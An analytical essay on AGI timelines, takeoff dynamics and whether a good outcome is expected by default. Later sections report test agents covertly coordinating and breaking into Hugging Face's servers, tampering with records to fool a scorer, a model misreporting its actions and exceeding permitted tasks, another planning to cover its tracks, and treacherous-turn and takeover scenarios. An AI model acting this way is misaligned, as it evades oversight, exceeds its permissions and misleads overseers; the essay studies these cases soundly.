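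Nothing rules out AGI arriving in 2060 or later. Progress could slow if money or chips ran short, or if AI couldn't work reliably on long, unstructured projects without the breakthrough that half of Cybernews' respondents expect. Nobody has shown that AGI must arrive at all, although the idea that it can't looks much weaker than it did in 2006.

The evidence counts against confidence in either an early or a late date. Katja Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that researchers in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. That 10% now looks too high because it includes physical work. But anyone who puts the chance of AI matching top professionals in office work by 2030 below a few percent has to explain why trends that have held for seven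 years should break almost immediately, while a forecast above 90% needs a reason to think that reliability and unstructured work will cause no serious delay. Bostrom's argument for early preparation needs only a real chance of an early date, and the evidence for that is much better than it was when he first made the argument.

Several of these forecasts will be easy to check. Mowshowitz says he will be surprised if no company has anything close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and in that case the AI Futures Project's central forecast will also have been wrong. Both assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so if companies or governments do, a missed date won't show whether the forecasters misjudged the technology.

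## How much warning there would be

People may get some warning of superintelligence even if nobody can predict when it will arrive. If the first clear signs appeared twenty years ahead, governments could reasonably put off expensive preparations until then, but if they appeared only two weeks ahead, waiting for them would be disastrous. The speed of the takeoff therefore determines how much work people have to finish before clear signs appear.

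Bostrom divides takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to train experts, try out laws and replace the bad ones. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people could respond, but they couldn't be confident that their response was good enough. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, though many writers use the term for anything up to a few months. In a takeoff of minutes to days, he writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," and people could rely only on preparations they had already made.

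Bostrom doesn't rule out a slow takeoff, but he thinks faster ones deserve serious attention. Following Yudkowsky, he suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so an AI that improved steadily might spend very little time in the human range. He compares AI progress to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station." So far progress has been slower than this suggests, since AI systems have spent several years ahead of most people at some tasks and behind them at others.

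Even a moderate takeoff would be hard to manage. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries of the century after 1925 arriving in ten years. Physicists would test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed its leaders would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day. The danger is that discoveries would speed up while people still thought, argued and held elections at their usual speed.

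### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom summarises what sets the speed of a takeoff in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows as the system improves, and whether improvement speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes.

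In this model, the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, which starts at 1. The constant c sets the initial pace.

If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential:

dI/dt = cI, so I = e^(ct)

If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, because each improvement makes the next one easier, I becomes infinite after a finite time:

dI/dt = cI², so I = 1 ÷ (1 − ct)

If recalcitrance rises as I², growth slows to the pace of a square root:

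dI/dt = c ÷ I, so I = √(1 + 2ct)

The table gives results for c = 1 per year, along with a case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to I and growth is linear.

| Recalcitrance | I after 3 months | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 1.33 | 6 months | 10.8 months | 11.9 months |
| Constant | 1.28 | 8.3 months | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
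| Rises as I | 1.25 | 1 year | 9 years | 99 years |
| Rises as I² | 1.22 | 18 months | 49.5 years | 5,000 years |

In the fastest case, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single year. No real system can become infinitely intelligent, so a physical limit must eventually raise recalcitrance and make the formula stop applying. But the system could improve enormously before it reached that limit.

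After three months (the first column of results), the fastest and slowest cases differ by less than 10%, so someone with an imprecise measure of progress couldn't tell them apart. After nine months, I is 4 in the fastest case and 2.1 in the exponential one. That difference is obvious, but by then only three months remain in the fastest case.

The equation can't predict which case is real, partly because Bostrom gives no units for intelligence. The choice of scale alone can change the answer. For example, if a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly.

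Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid this problem by using algorithmic efficiency, which researchers can measure. Efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Suppose it rises by 1% while the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. If the rate of new improvements then rises by more than 1%, the growth rate keeps rising by itself. If it rises by exactly 1%, progress is exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls. The four cases in the table correspond to changes of 2%, 1%, 0% and −1% in the rate of new improvements.

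In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1%, so companies have needed more and more researchers to keep growth steady. AI could be different, because better AI can do some of the research. But if the difficulty of finding improvements rises quickly enough, even fully automated research will slow down.

### Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance

One reason Bostrom gives is that a new system might have large unused resources available to it. If the software arrived late, there could already be far more chips than it needed to run, and a huge amount of human writing for it to read. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading-group discussion on LessWrong, objected that people had probably used up these resources, and that each could provide only one boost. The objection looks stronger now that companies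 have trained their models on much of the internet and compete for chips.

The participant concluded that the case for a fast takeoff depended on a huge increase in effort. Bostrom expected people to invest heavily in a promising project until it could drive its own improvement. Investors have now supplied much of that money, but they did so publicly and over several years. This makes a sudden jump in human effort less likely, but it doesn't settle how much effort the systems themselves will add.

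Bostrom also suggests that human-level AI might be held up by one missing key insight. Every other part of the system would be ready by the time someone found it, so the AI could jump from well below human level to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this grossly implausible, because human intelligence has many parts and AI had progressed slowly but steadily for sixty years. Recent progress has been faster but still mostly continuous. A missing insight could still matter, for instance if systems needed one to keep learning after training. But it would be unusual for one discovery to supply everything else that today's systems lack.

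### Limits on data and prediction

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that recalcitrance is likely to rise, because a system might find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows in a straight line, as in the table's third row, instead of exploding. Benthall says that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance, though Bostrom had raised the possibility in 2000.

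Benthall then examines prediction, which many dangerous abilities require, including hacking and manipulating people. An ideal predictor begins with some view of how likely each hypothesis H is, and revises it when it sees data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

A system could improve its predictions in four ways. It could calculate them more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It could calculate them faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better beliefs about which hypotheses are likely, but it has no intelligent way to choose those beliefs without data. Or it could collect more informative data, which requires interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't become much better at prediction just by rewriting itself. It needs chips and data, which may become harder to get.

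Benthall's subtitle presents his paper as a refutation of Bostrom, but he admits in the text that his argument is not decisive. Every system has limits, but the argument depends on how far away they are. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Nobody knows how many more improvements of that size remain. A takeoff also doesn't require a system that works alone, since AI companies spend heavily to supply their systems with chips and data.

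Benthall's point about data is much stronger for some skills than for others. A system that writes programs can run them to see whether they work, so it can generate much of its own training data. But it can't quickly find out whether a new drug is safe or a peace treaty will last. His argument therefore counts heavily against a takeoff that covers every field within days, but much less against rapid progress in software and mathematics.

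### Innovation in many places, and slow adoption

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, expects AI to advance as most technologies do, through many small improvements that competing teams copy from or sell to each other. He therefore thinks a single project is unlikely to leave the rest of the world far behind. Several companies are now only months apart in the AI race, which fits his view quite well.

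But innovation can be spread out and still be fast. Hanson's own figures on past growth allow for a world economy that doubles every two weeks. A short lead also becomes more valuable as progress accelerates. A company three months ahead has systems that are 19% more capable if capabilities double every year, and eight times as capable if they double every month.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since they first had to rearrange their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy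 too, with change slowest where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

They are probably right about hospitals and courts. But an intelligence explosion mainly requires adoption by AI companies, whose staff understand the technology and can use a new model the day it is ready. Slow adoption elsewhere could even reduce the warning most people get, because the systems inside the laboratories could change a great deal with little effect on ordinary life.

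Outside institutions can still slow the companies down. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on ever more chips, such cancellations will limit the takeoff as well as the spread of its products.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a general reason to expect acceleration despite these obstacles. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. When AI's contribution matches the human one, total research effort should begin to grow at something like AI's rate. The argument holds only if AI can substitute for researchers and if the extra effort produces discoveries. A shortage of computers, for example, would limit how much additional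 researchers could achieve.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI accelerates its own development. That evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure of AI's role in its AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached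 AL5.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work Claude does, and a large share doesn't guarantee a large gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Even if AI did 90% instantly, the company would work only ten times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

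METR's November report on Anthropic is better evidence about speed. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives the central estimate for model development as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own index of test results. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI use in research, though with great uncertainty. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish's summary that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but the pace could accelerate further by default.

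Anthropic judged that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR's central estimate is compatible with this, since if AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7. But at the upper end of the interval, AI alone would have raised it to about 2.4, so the evidence doesn't rule out a doubling.

Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Such answers deserve little weight, because people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help, and finishing a task sooner doesn't make experiments run faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already questioned the company's use of staff surveys. It also argued that the company had overlooked the possibility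 that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. A microphone near a loudspeaker makes a voice louder at first, and it begins to howl only when each pass through the amplifier adds more than the room absorbs. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI research is to that point. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1:

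- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
- The response of capabilities to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate it at 6.5.
- The response of research to capabilities is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on that index. Call this x.

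The condition is therefore

1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 0.154, or about 15%

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this estimate, progress would sustain its own acceleration only if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To find the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points less. They take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported for Mythos Preview, and assume no gain at the start:

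x = ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

With these figures the product is 0.56, a little over half the strength the loop needs. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. A twofold gain would give only 4%.

The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, counting improvements made after a model's initial training. With research effort still tripling, that would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. They would need much better data on spending, staff and computing to settle this. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in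 six months.

They expect the feedback to strengthen as models become more useful. Models have been weak at judging which experiment to try next, but they seem to be improving. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

The calculation therefore doesn't conflict with the September warning from Hinton, Bengio and others that an intelligence explosion could happen, since Cunningham and colleagues were estimating how strong the feedback is now. Feedback at half strength offers some reassurance about the present, but very little about a year in which Claude's share of the work might rise as fast as it did between February and August.

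Even if the product passed 1, it might not stay above 1. Suppose training has two equally expensive steps, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that step free, the total cost would fall by half, and then progress would stall until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI could accelerate in areas where computers can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics, well before it does in the rest of the economy. Such a takeoff would probably bring months of very rapid progress in some fields and ordinary progress in others.

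### What a fast takeoff would look like from outside

| Measure | Who measured it | Latest result | What would suggest a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 | Most research reaches AL5, and the pace rises with it |
| Anthropic's pace of improvement compared with before October 2025 | METR | 1.9 times in October 2026 | The pace keeps doubling at shorter and shorter intervals, without more chips or staff |
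| Gain in research productivity per index point | Cunningham and colleagues | About 9% | More than 15% across several new models |

The second result would be the most convincing, because it would show the acceleration itself. Full automation is a weaker sign, since progress could speed up a lot before it or slow down after it. The third is useful mainly because it might give earlier warning. Cunningham works at METR, so the last two rows don't come from entirely separate groups. Faster progress on well-defined programming tasks alone would not be enough evidence of a fast takeoff, because it might not last. If systems also improved rapidly at long, unstructured projects, a fast takeoff would be much more likely.

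People outside the companies may have trouble seeing any of this. McCandlish said Anthropic had withheld its evidence about what was causing the speed-up partly because it could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means companies may be least willing to publish the most useful evidence of a takeoff.

Measurement also takes time. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, about twelve weeks after it began. That was quick for a study of this kind, and would be quick enough for a takeoff that lasted several years. But in the fastest case in Bostrom's equation, the system is only about four times its starting level twelve weeks before the blow-up, so a study begun then would still be unfinished when the takeoff ended.

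## Whether a good outcome can be expected by default

A fast takeoff would leave people little time to correct a superintelligence, so the outcome would depend heavily on the goals it already had. A good outcome "by default" is one that happens if developers do only what they would do anyway to sell useful products. Kurzweil largely expects this, partly because he thinks people will merge with their machines. Bostrom doesn't expect it, and his argument starts from two claims about intelligence and goals.

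### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, in principle, a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. An agent could be extremely skilled in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on one island.

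He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that a superintelligence might know what is right without being moved to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support him, but the thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. Even if moral beliefs could motivate a system, a stronger desire might override them, or the system might plan superbly without ever forming them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is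 what would make a superintelligence powerful.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom therefore expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computers, even if it has no fear of death, because both help it calculate more digits.

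An AI system with a modest goal could still use far more resources than the goal seems to require. A system told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the system has no penalty for using resources and no other use for them, it never has a reason to stop. Even a small penalty would make it stop after a few counts, so a lot depends on details that its designers might not think about.

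The thesis has other limits. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. It might not seek resources if equally powerful rivals already hold them. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as another continues to pursue the goal.

### From possible to likely

Together, the two theses show that a superintelligence could be dangerous. It could be wise without being kind, and it could interfere with people even if its goal sounded harmless. If it helped people only because doing so served another goal, it would stop when harming them served that goal better.

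Neither thesis gives a probability. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends a narrower version of orthogonality. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, which leaves open whether anyone will make one. For a catastrophe to be likely, four more things have to be likely as well:

1. Developers fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intend.
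2. The goals it has instead would be disastrous for people if it pursued them on a large scale.
3. Nobody notices and corrects the problem in time.
4. The system becomes powerful enough to get its way.

If each of the four steps has a 95% probability, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 81% (0.95⁴). At 80% per step it is 41%, and at 50% it is about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can accept both theses and still disagree greatly about the risk.

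### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares think every step is close to certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the first step of their argument. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training. They don't write its goals, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares think very few of them would still be good for people once the system became much more powerful.

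They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people came to want sex and sweet food. When they had the technology, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. An AI's goals might likewise match its training only while its options are limited.

They argue for a ban because, if every superintelligence would kill everyone, a careful company at the front of the race is no better than a careless one. They want an international treaty that stops the work everywhere, with inspectors monitoring large collections of AI chips and governments ready to use force against a country that refuses. They point out that each country would have a selfish reason to comply, since winning the race would kill its own people too. But this reason depends on the claim that extinction is nearly certain. A government that put the risk at 10% might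 decide to gamble, especially if it expected a rival to gamble first.

The comparison with evolution leaves out developers' ability to look for unwanted goals and retrain a system before they release it. Natural selection has no intentions, and it couldn't inspect a brain or change course when people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that inspection and retraining work only on systems too weak to hide their goals or resist being changed, and that people won't get a second attempt with a stronger system. They may be right, but their answer depends on the third step, where near-certainty is hard to justify because nobody yet knows how well researchers will be able to detect hidden goals in much stronger systems.

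### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who leads the open-source AGI project OpenCog, accepts that superintelligence is possible and that machines could reach it by improving themselves. But in his review *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), he complains that Bostrom repeatedly treats what is possible as likely. In Goertzel's reading, Bostrom answers only "maybe" in the chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?". Goertzel argues that mere possibility is little reason to worry, since the laws of thermodynamics also allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken.

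He objects equally to the claim that a "wide range" of goals would lead to the same intermediate aims, because the phrase could mean 90% of possible minds or 0.01%, and nobody knows enough to say which.

Goertzel's most important point is that an AI's goals will depend on how it is developed. Developers will build particular systems, use them and teach them, and later systems will grow out of those. People who predict doom often imagine a mind picked at random from all possible minds, which probably wouldn't care about people. But even if many possible minds are dangerous, we can infer very little from that about the minds people will actually make.

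Bostrom partly anticipates this in his 2012 paper, where he discusses predicting a system's goals from its designers' intentions or from the human brain it was copied from. Neither method treats the goals as random. But a system can be far from random and still turn out badly. For example, breeders carefully shaped the pug over many generations, and many pugs struggle to breathe.

Goertzel also concedes more than his conclusion suggests, since he tends to agree that a friendly AGI, left free to rewrite itself, would probably drift away from its original goals. He hopes in part that a superintelligence indifferent to people might go somewhere they can't detect and leave them alone. He says people can no more predict this than ants can predict whether human settlers will destroy their colony. This unpredictability is a fair reason to call neither doom nor safety probable.

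He also doubts that every AI system would try to preserve itself. If AI systems competed, the winners might be those willing to create powerful successors very different from themselves. This counts against Bostrom's thesis, but it would also be a problem for anyone relying on an AI to keep its good values.

Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel sees no reason to think this especially likely. He proposes that researchers study weaker systems to find out when it happens, which they can now do.

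### Models that learn from people

In 2015 Goertzel could only suppose that AI would absorb human values through contact with people. Language models have since made the optimists' case much stronger, because a model can't predict human writing well without representing what people want, what they find cruel and what they probably mean by a request. In his book, Bostrom imagines an AI that is told to make people smile and does it by paralysing their faces. Today's models can easily recognise that nobody who asked for smiles would want this.

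So developers need to get a model to act on human values it already represents, rather than write those values out in full, and they can correct it when it doesn't. They get constant practice, since huge numbers of people use the models and complain when something goes wrong. Customers also prefer products that do as they ask, which gives even companies that never think about extinction a reason to fix most failures.

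All of this is progress, and it makes a randomly chosen mind a poor guide to the systems companies are building. But customers reward companies for fixing the failures that customers notice, so a model that behaved well now and would behave badly only if it could seize power would lose no sales. Models that learn from human writing also inherit human values only loosely. Bostrom warned that later enhancement might corrupt the values of even an exact digital copy of a human brain.

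Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gives a more specific reply to critics of the paperclip story, who said that language models only imitate people, so one that imitates a nice person will be nice. The essay answers, following Kokotajlo's group, that companies wanted agents that could carry out long tasks, so they added training that rewards success at coding, hacking and games. Such training could teach a model to pursue success at its current task, to repeat whatever earned rewards before, and to gain abilities that make success easier. As an example of the second tendency, the essay cites OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add one and one in about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because its training had rewarded calculator use.

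In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani, who posts as RohanS (2026), is about 90% confident that current systems try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligences, so he puts the probability of both at 72%. Even then, he thinks misalignment would carry more than a 10% existential risk, because of the few requests on which such systems behave differently. A chatbot that goes badly wrong once in a million conversations does limited harm, but a superintelligence in charge of important systems could cause a catastrophe by going wrong once.

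Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to RohanS that he thought most of the danger came from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, though rare failures make those systems more likely. Kokotajlo also replied, asking whether the claim about current AI would be true of human slaves. The comparison is uncomfortable but useful, because people who obey under someone else's power may have quite different plans for when they are free.

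### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using fewer safeguards than it does in its products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They broke into its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

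METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. Early accounts had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had found a general way to produce the answers within hours. They believed the scorer would reject any answer they had reached by cheating. The scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

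These agents had the narrow goal of passing a test, and many had no honest way to do it. Nobody gave them the goal of breaking into companies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. As the agents got stuck, they looked for information, passwords and control of more computers. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group. Bostrom had predicted behaviour much like this.

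Self-preservation is more complicated. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, giving up their chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Bostrom's remark about expendable copies explains some of this, but the agents had different tasks and often helped one another without benefiting their own work. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because training that teaches agents to work in teams had carried over to situations where it wanted them to work alone. So Goertzel was right that training would shape what AI systems pursue, though in this case it did so in a way their developers did not want.

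The agents' reasoning also tests the hope that human writing will give AI workable values. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." Others recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. One hesitated for this reason, but went ahead when another agent told it to, treating that as authorisation. The agents that continued understood what people wanted well enough to say so, but this didn't stop them.

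Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system, and that the company found more than 50 cases of agents posting users' images on photo-sharing sites. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

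Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed than the official report. In her own account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then recruit later models. She also says that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the same inquiry, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They did tamper with records of their own work to fool the scorer, but a human investigator would have to rely on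 the same records.

OpenAI's account also contains encouraging evidence. In its tests, giving a model the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own findings, and its monitoring may have benefited from hindsight. People had a chance to catch the problem even without these measures. One OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the messages were.

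For METR's inquiry, three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that METR says are often unreliable. The inquiry is still much better evidence than OpenAI's own account alone.

### A shelved model and ten repaired failures

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

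Optimists can fairly say the safeguards worked, since tests found the problem before customers did and the company gave up a valuable launch. But the model behaved worse than its predecessor, so greater ability had not made it more honest. OpenAI said it would look for the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions and use training that rewards the right behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that the company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Retraining of this kind might make a model honest, or it might remove only the kinds of dishonesty that the tests detect, and passing the same tests afterwards wouldn't show which had happened.

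OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some reassurance that tests can predict how models behave in real use. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how their developers are testing them respected warnings more often in real use, although such models might be expected to behave better in tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better outside them. But models keep getting better at spotting artificial situations, so developers have to keep making the tests more realistic.

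Anthropic has produced some of the best evidence for the optimists. In a study it published in August 2026, automated AI researchers mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. This supports Amodei's claim that current models are good material for safety research. It also makes Bostrom's "safety windfall" more plausible, because AI may greatly speed up the work it can do once it is cheap and capable.

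Ten out of ten is a small sample, though. If the true success rate were 74%, researchers would still get a perfect result about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). A larger problem is that researchers can target a failure only after somebody has noticed it. The study is good news about known failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about failures that nobody would see until it was too late.

Anthropic also rated the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". A model could deserve a low rating because it has good goals, because it couldn't do much harm with bad ones, or because people would catch it if it tried. Only good goals would still protect people from a system that could outwit them. Engadget quotes OpenAI's gloomier view that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

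### What carries over to superintelligence

Simple arithmetic shows how much less a good test result means if a dangerous system can pretend. Suppose researchers think a new system is equally likely to have good goals or to be pretending, and that a system with good goals passes their test 99% of the time. If a clumsy pretender passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of good goals from 50% to 83%:

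0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.20) = 0.83

If a skilled pretender passes 95% of the time, the same result raises it only to 51%.

This reasoning can be unfair to optimists, because it could make every good result worthless as evidence. But if the ability to pretend develops gradually, researchers should catch clumsy pretenders before skilled ones appear, and a long, careful search that found none would be real evidence of safety. They have already found some pretenders. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work. Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test, and Anthropic, which was reading its internal processing, found it planning to cover its tracks. Neither case amounts to a treacherous turn, which would require a system to cooperate for a long time while waiting for a chance to take power. But researchers are seeing deception while they can still study and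 correct it, as Goertzel hoped.

Bad behaviour doesn't carry over automatically either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks and few safeguards, and OpenAI can change both. It now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. A superintelligence might also have far better judgement than those agents, but that wouldn't be enough by itself, because some of the agents already knew they were going too far.

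The evidence therefore counts against expecting a good outcome without special effort. Ordinary training produced cheating that OpenAI had to work to reduce. The evidence also doesn't support near-certain extinction, because such work has reduced many known failures. But each repair depended on people being able to stop, examine and retrain a system, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to prevent all three.

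Researchers would learn most from a system that could have got away with doing something terrible but didn't. They can't safely give a dangerous system a real opportunity, so they have to stage one, and a superintelligence may be able to tell that it is staged.

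## What to do while the date is unknown

If no test can settle whether a superintelligence is safe, people need protections besides testing, such as outside inspectors, better security and agreements about who may launch one. Most of these take years to set up. Whether to begin now depends on how long the work takes, how likely superintelligence is to arrive early and how much the work would help.

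### When an early start pays

Suppose that preparation takes ten years, and that superintelligence has a constant 5% chance of arriving in each year until it does. If people start now, the chance that it arrives before they finish is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If they start in five years, they finish in fifteen, and the chance of being caught unready is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

The cost of waiting changes with the yearly chance of arrival:

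| Chance of arrival each year | Caught unready if they start now | Caught unready if they start in five years | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| 5% | 40% | 54% | 14 points |
| 10% | 65% | 79% | 14 points |
| 20% | 89% | 96% | 7 points |

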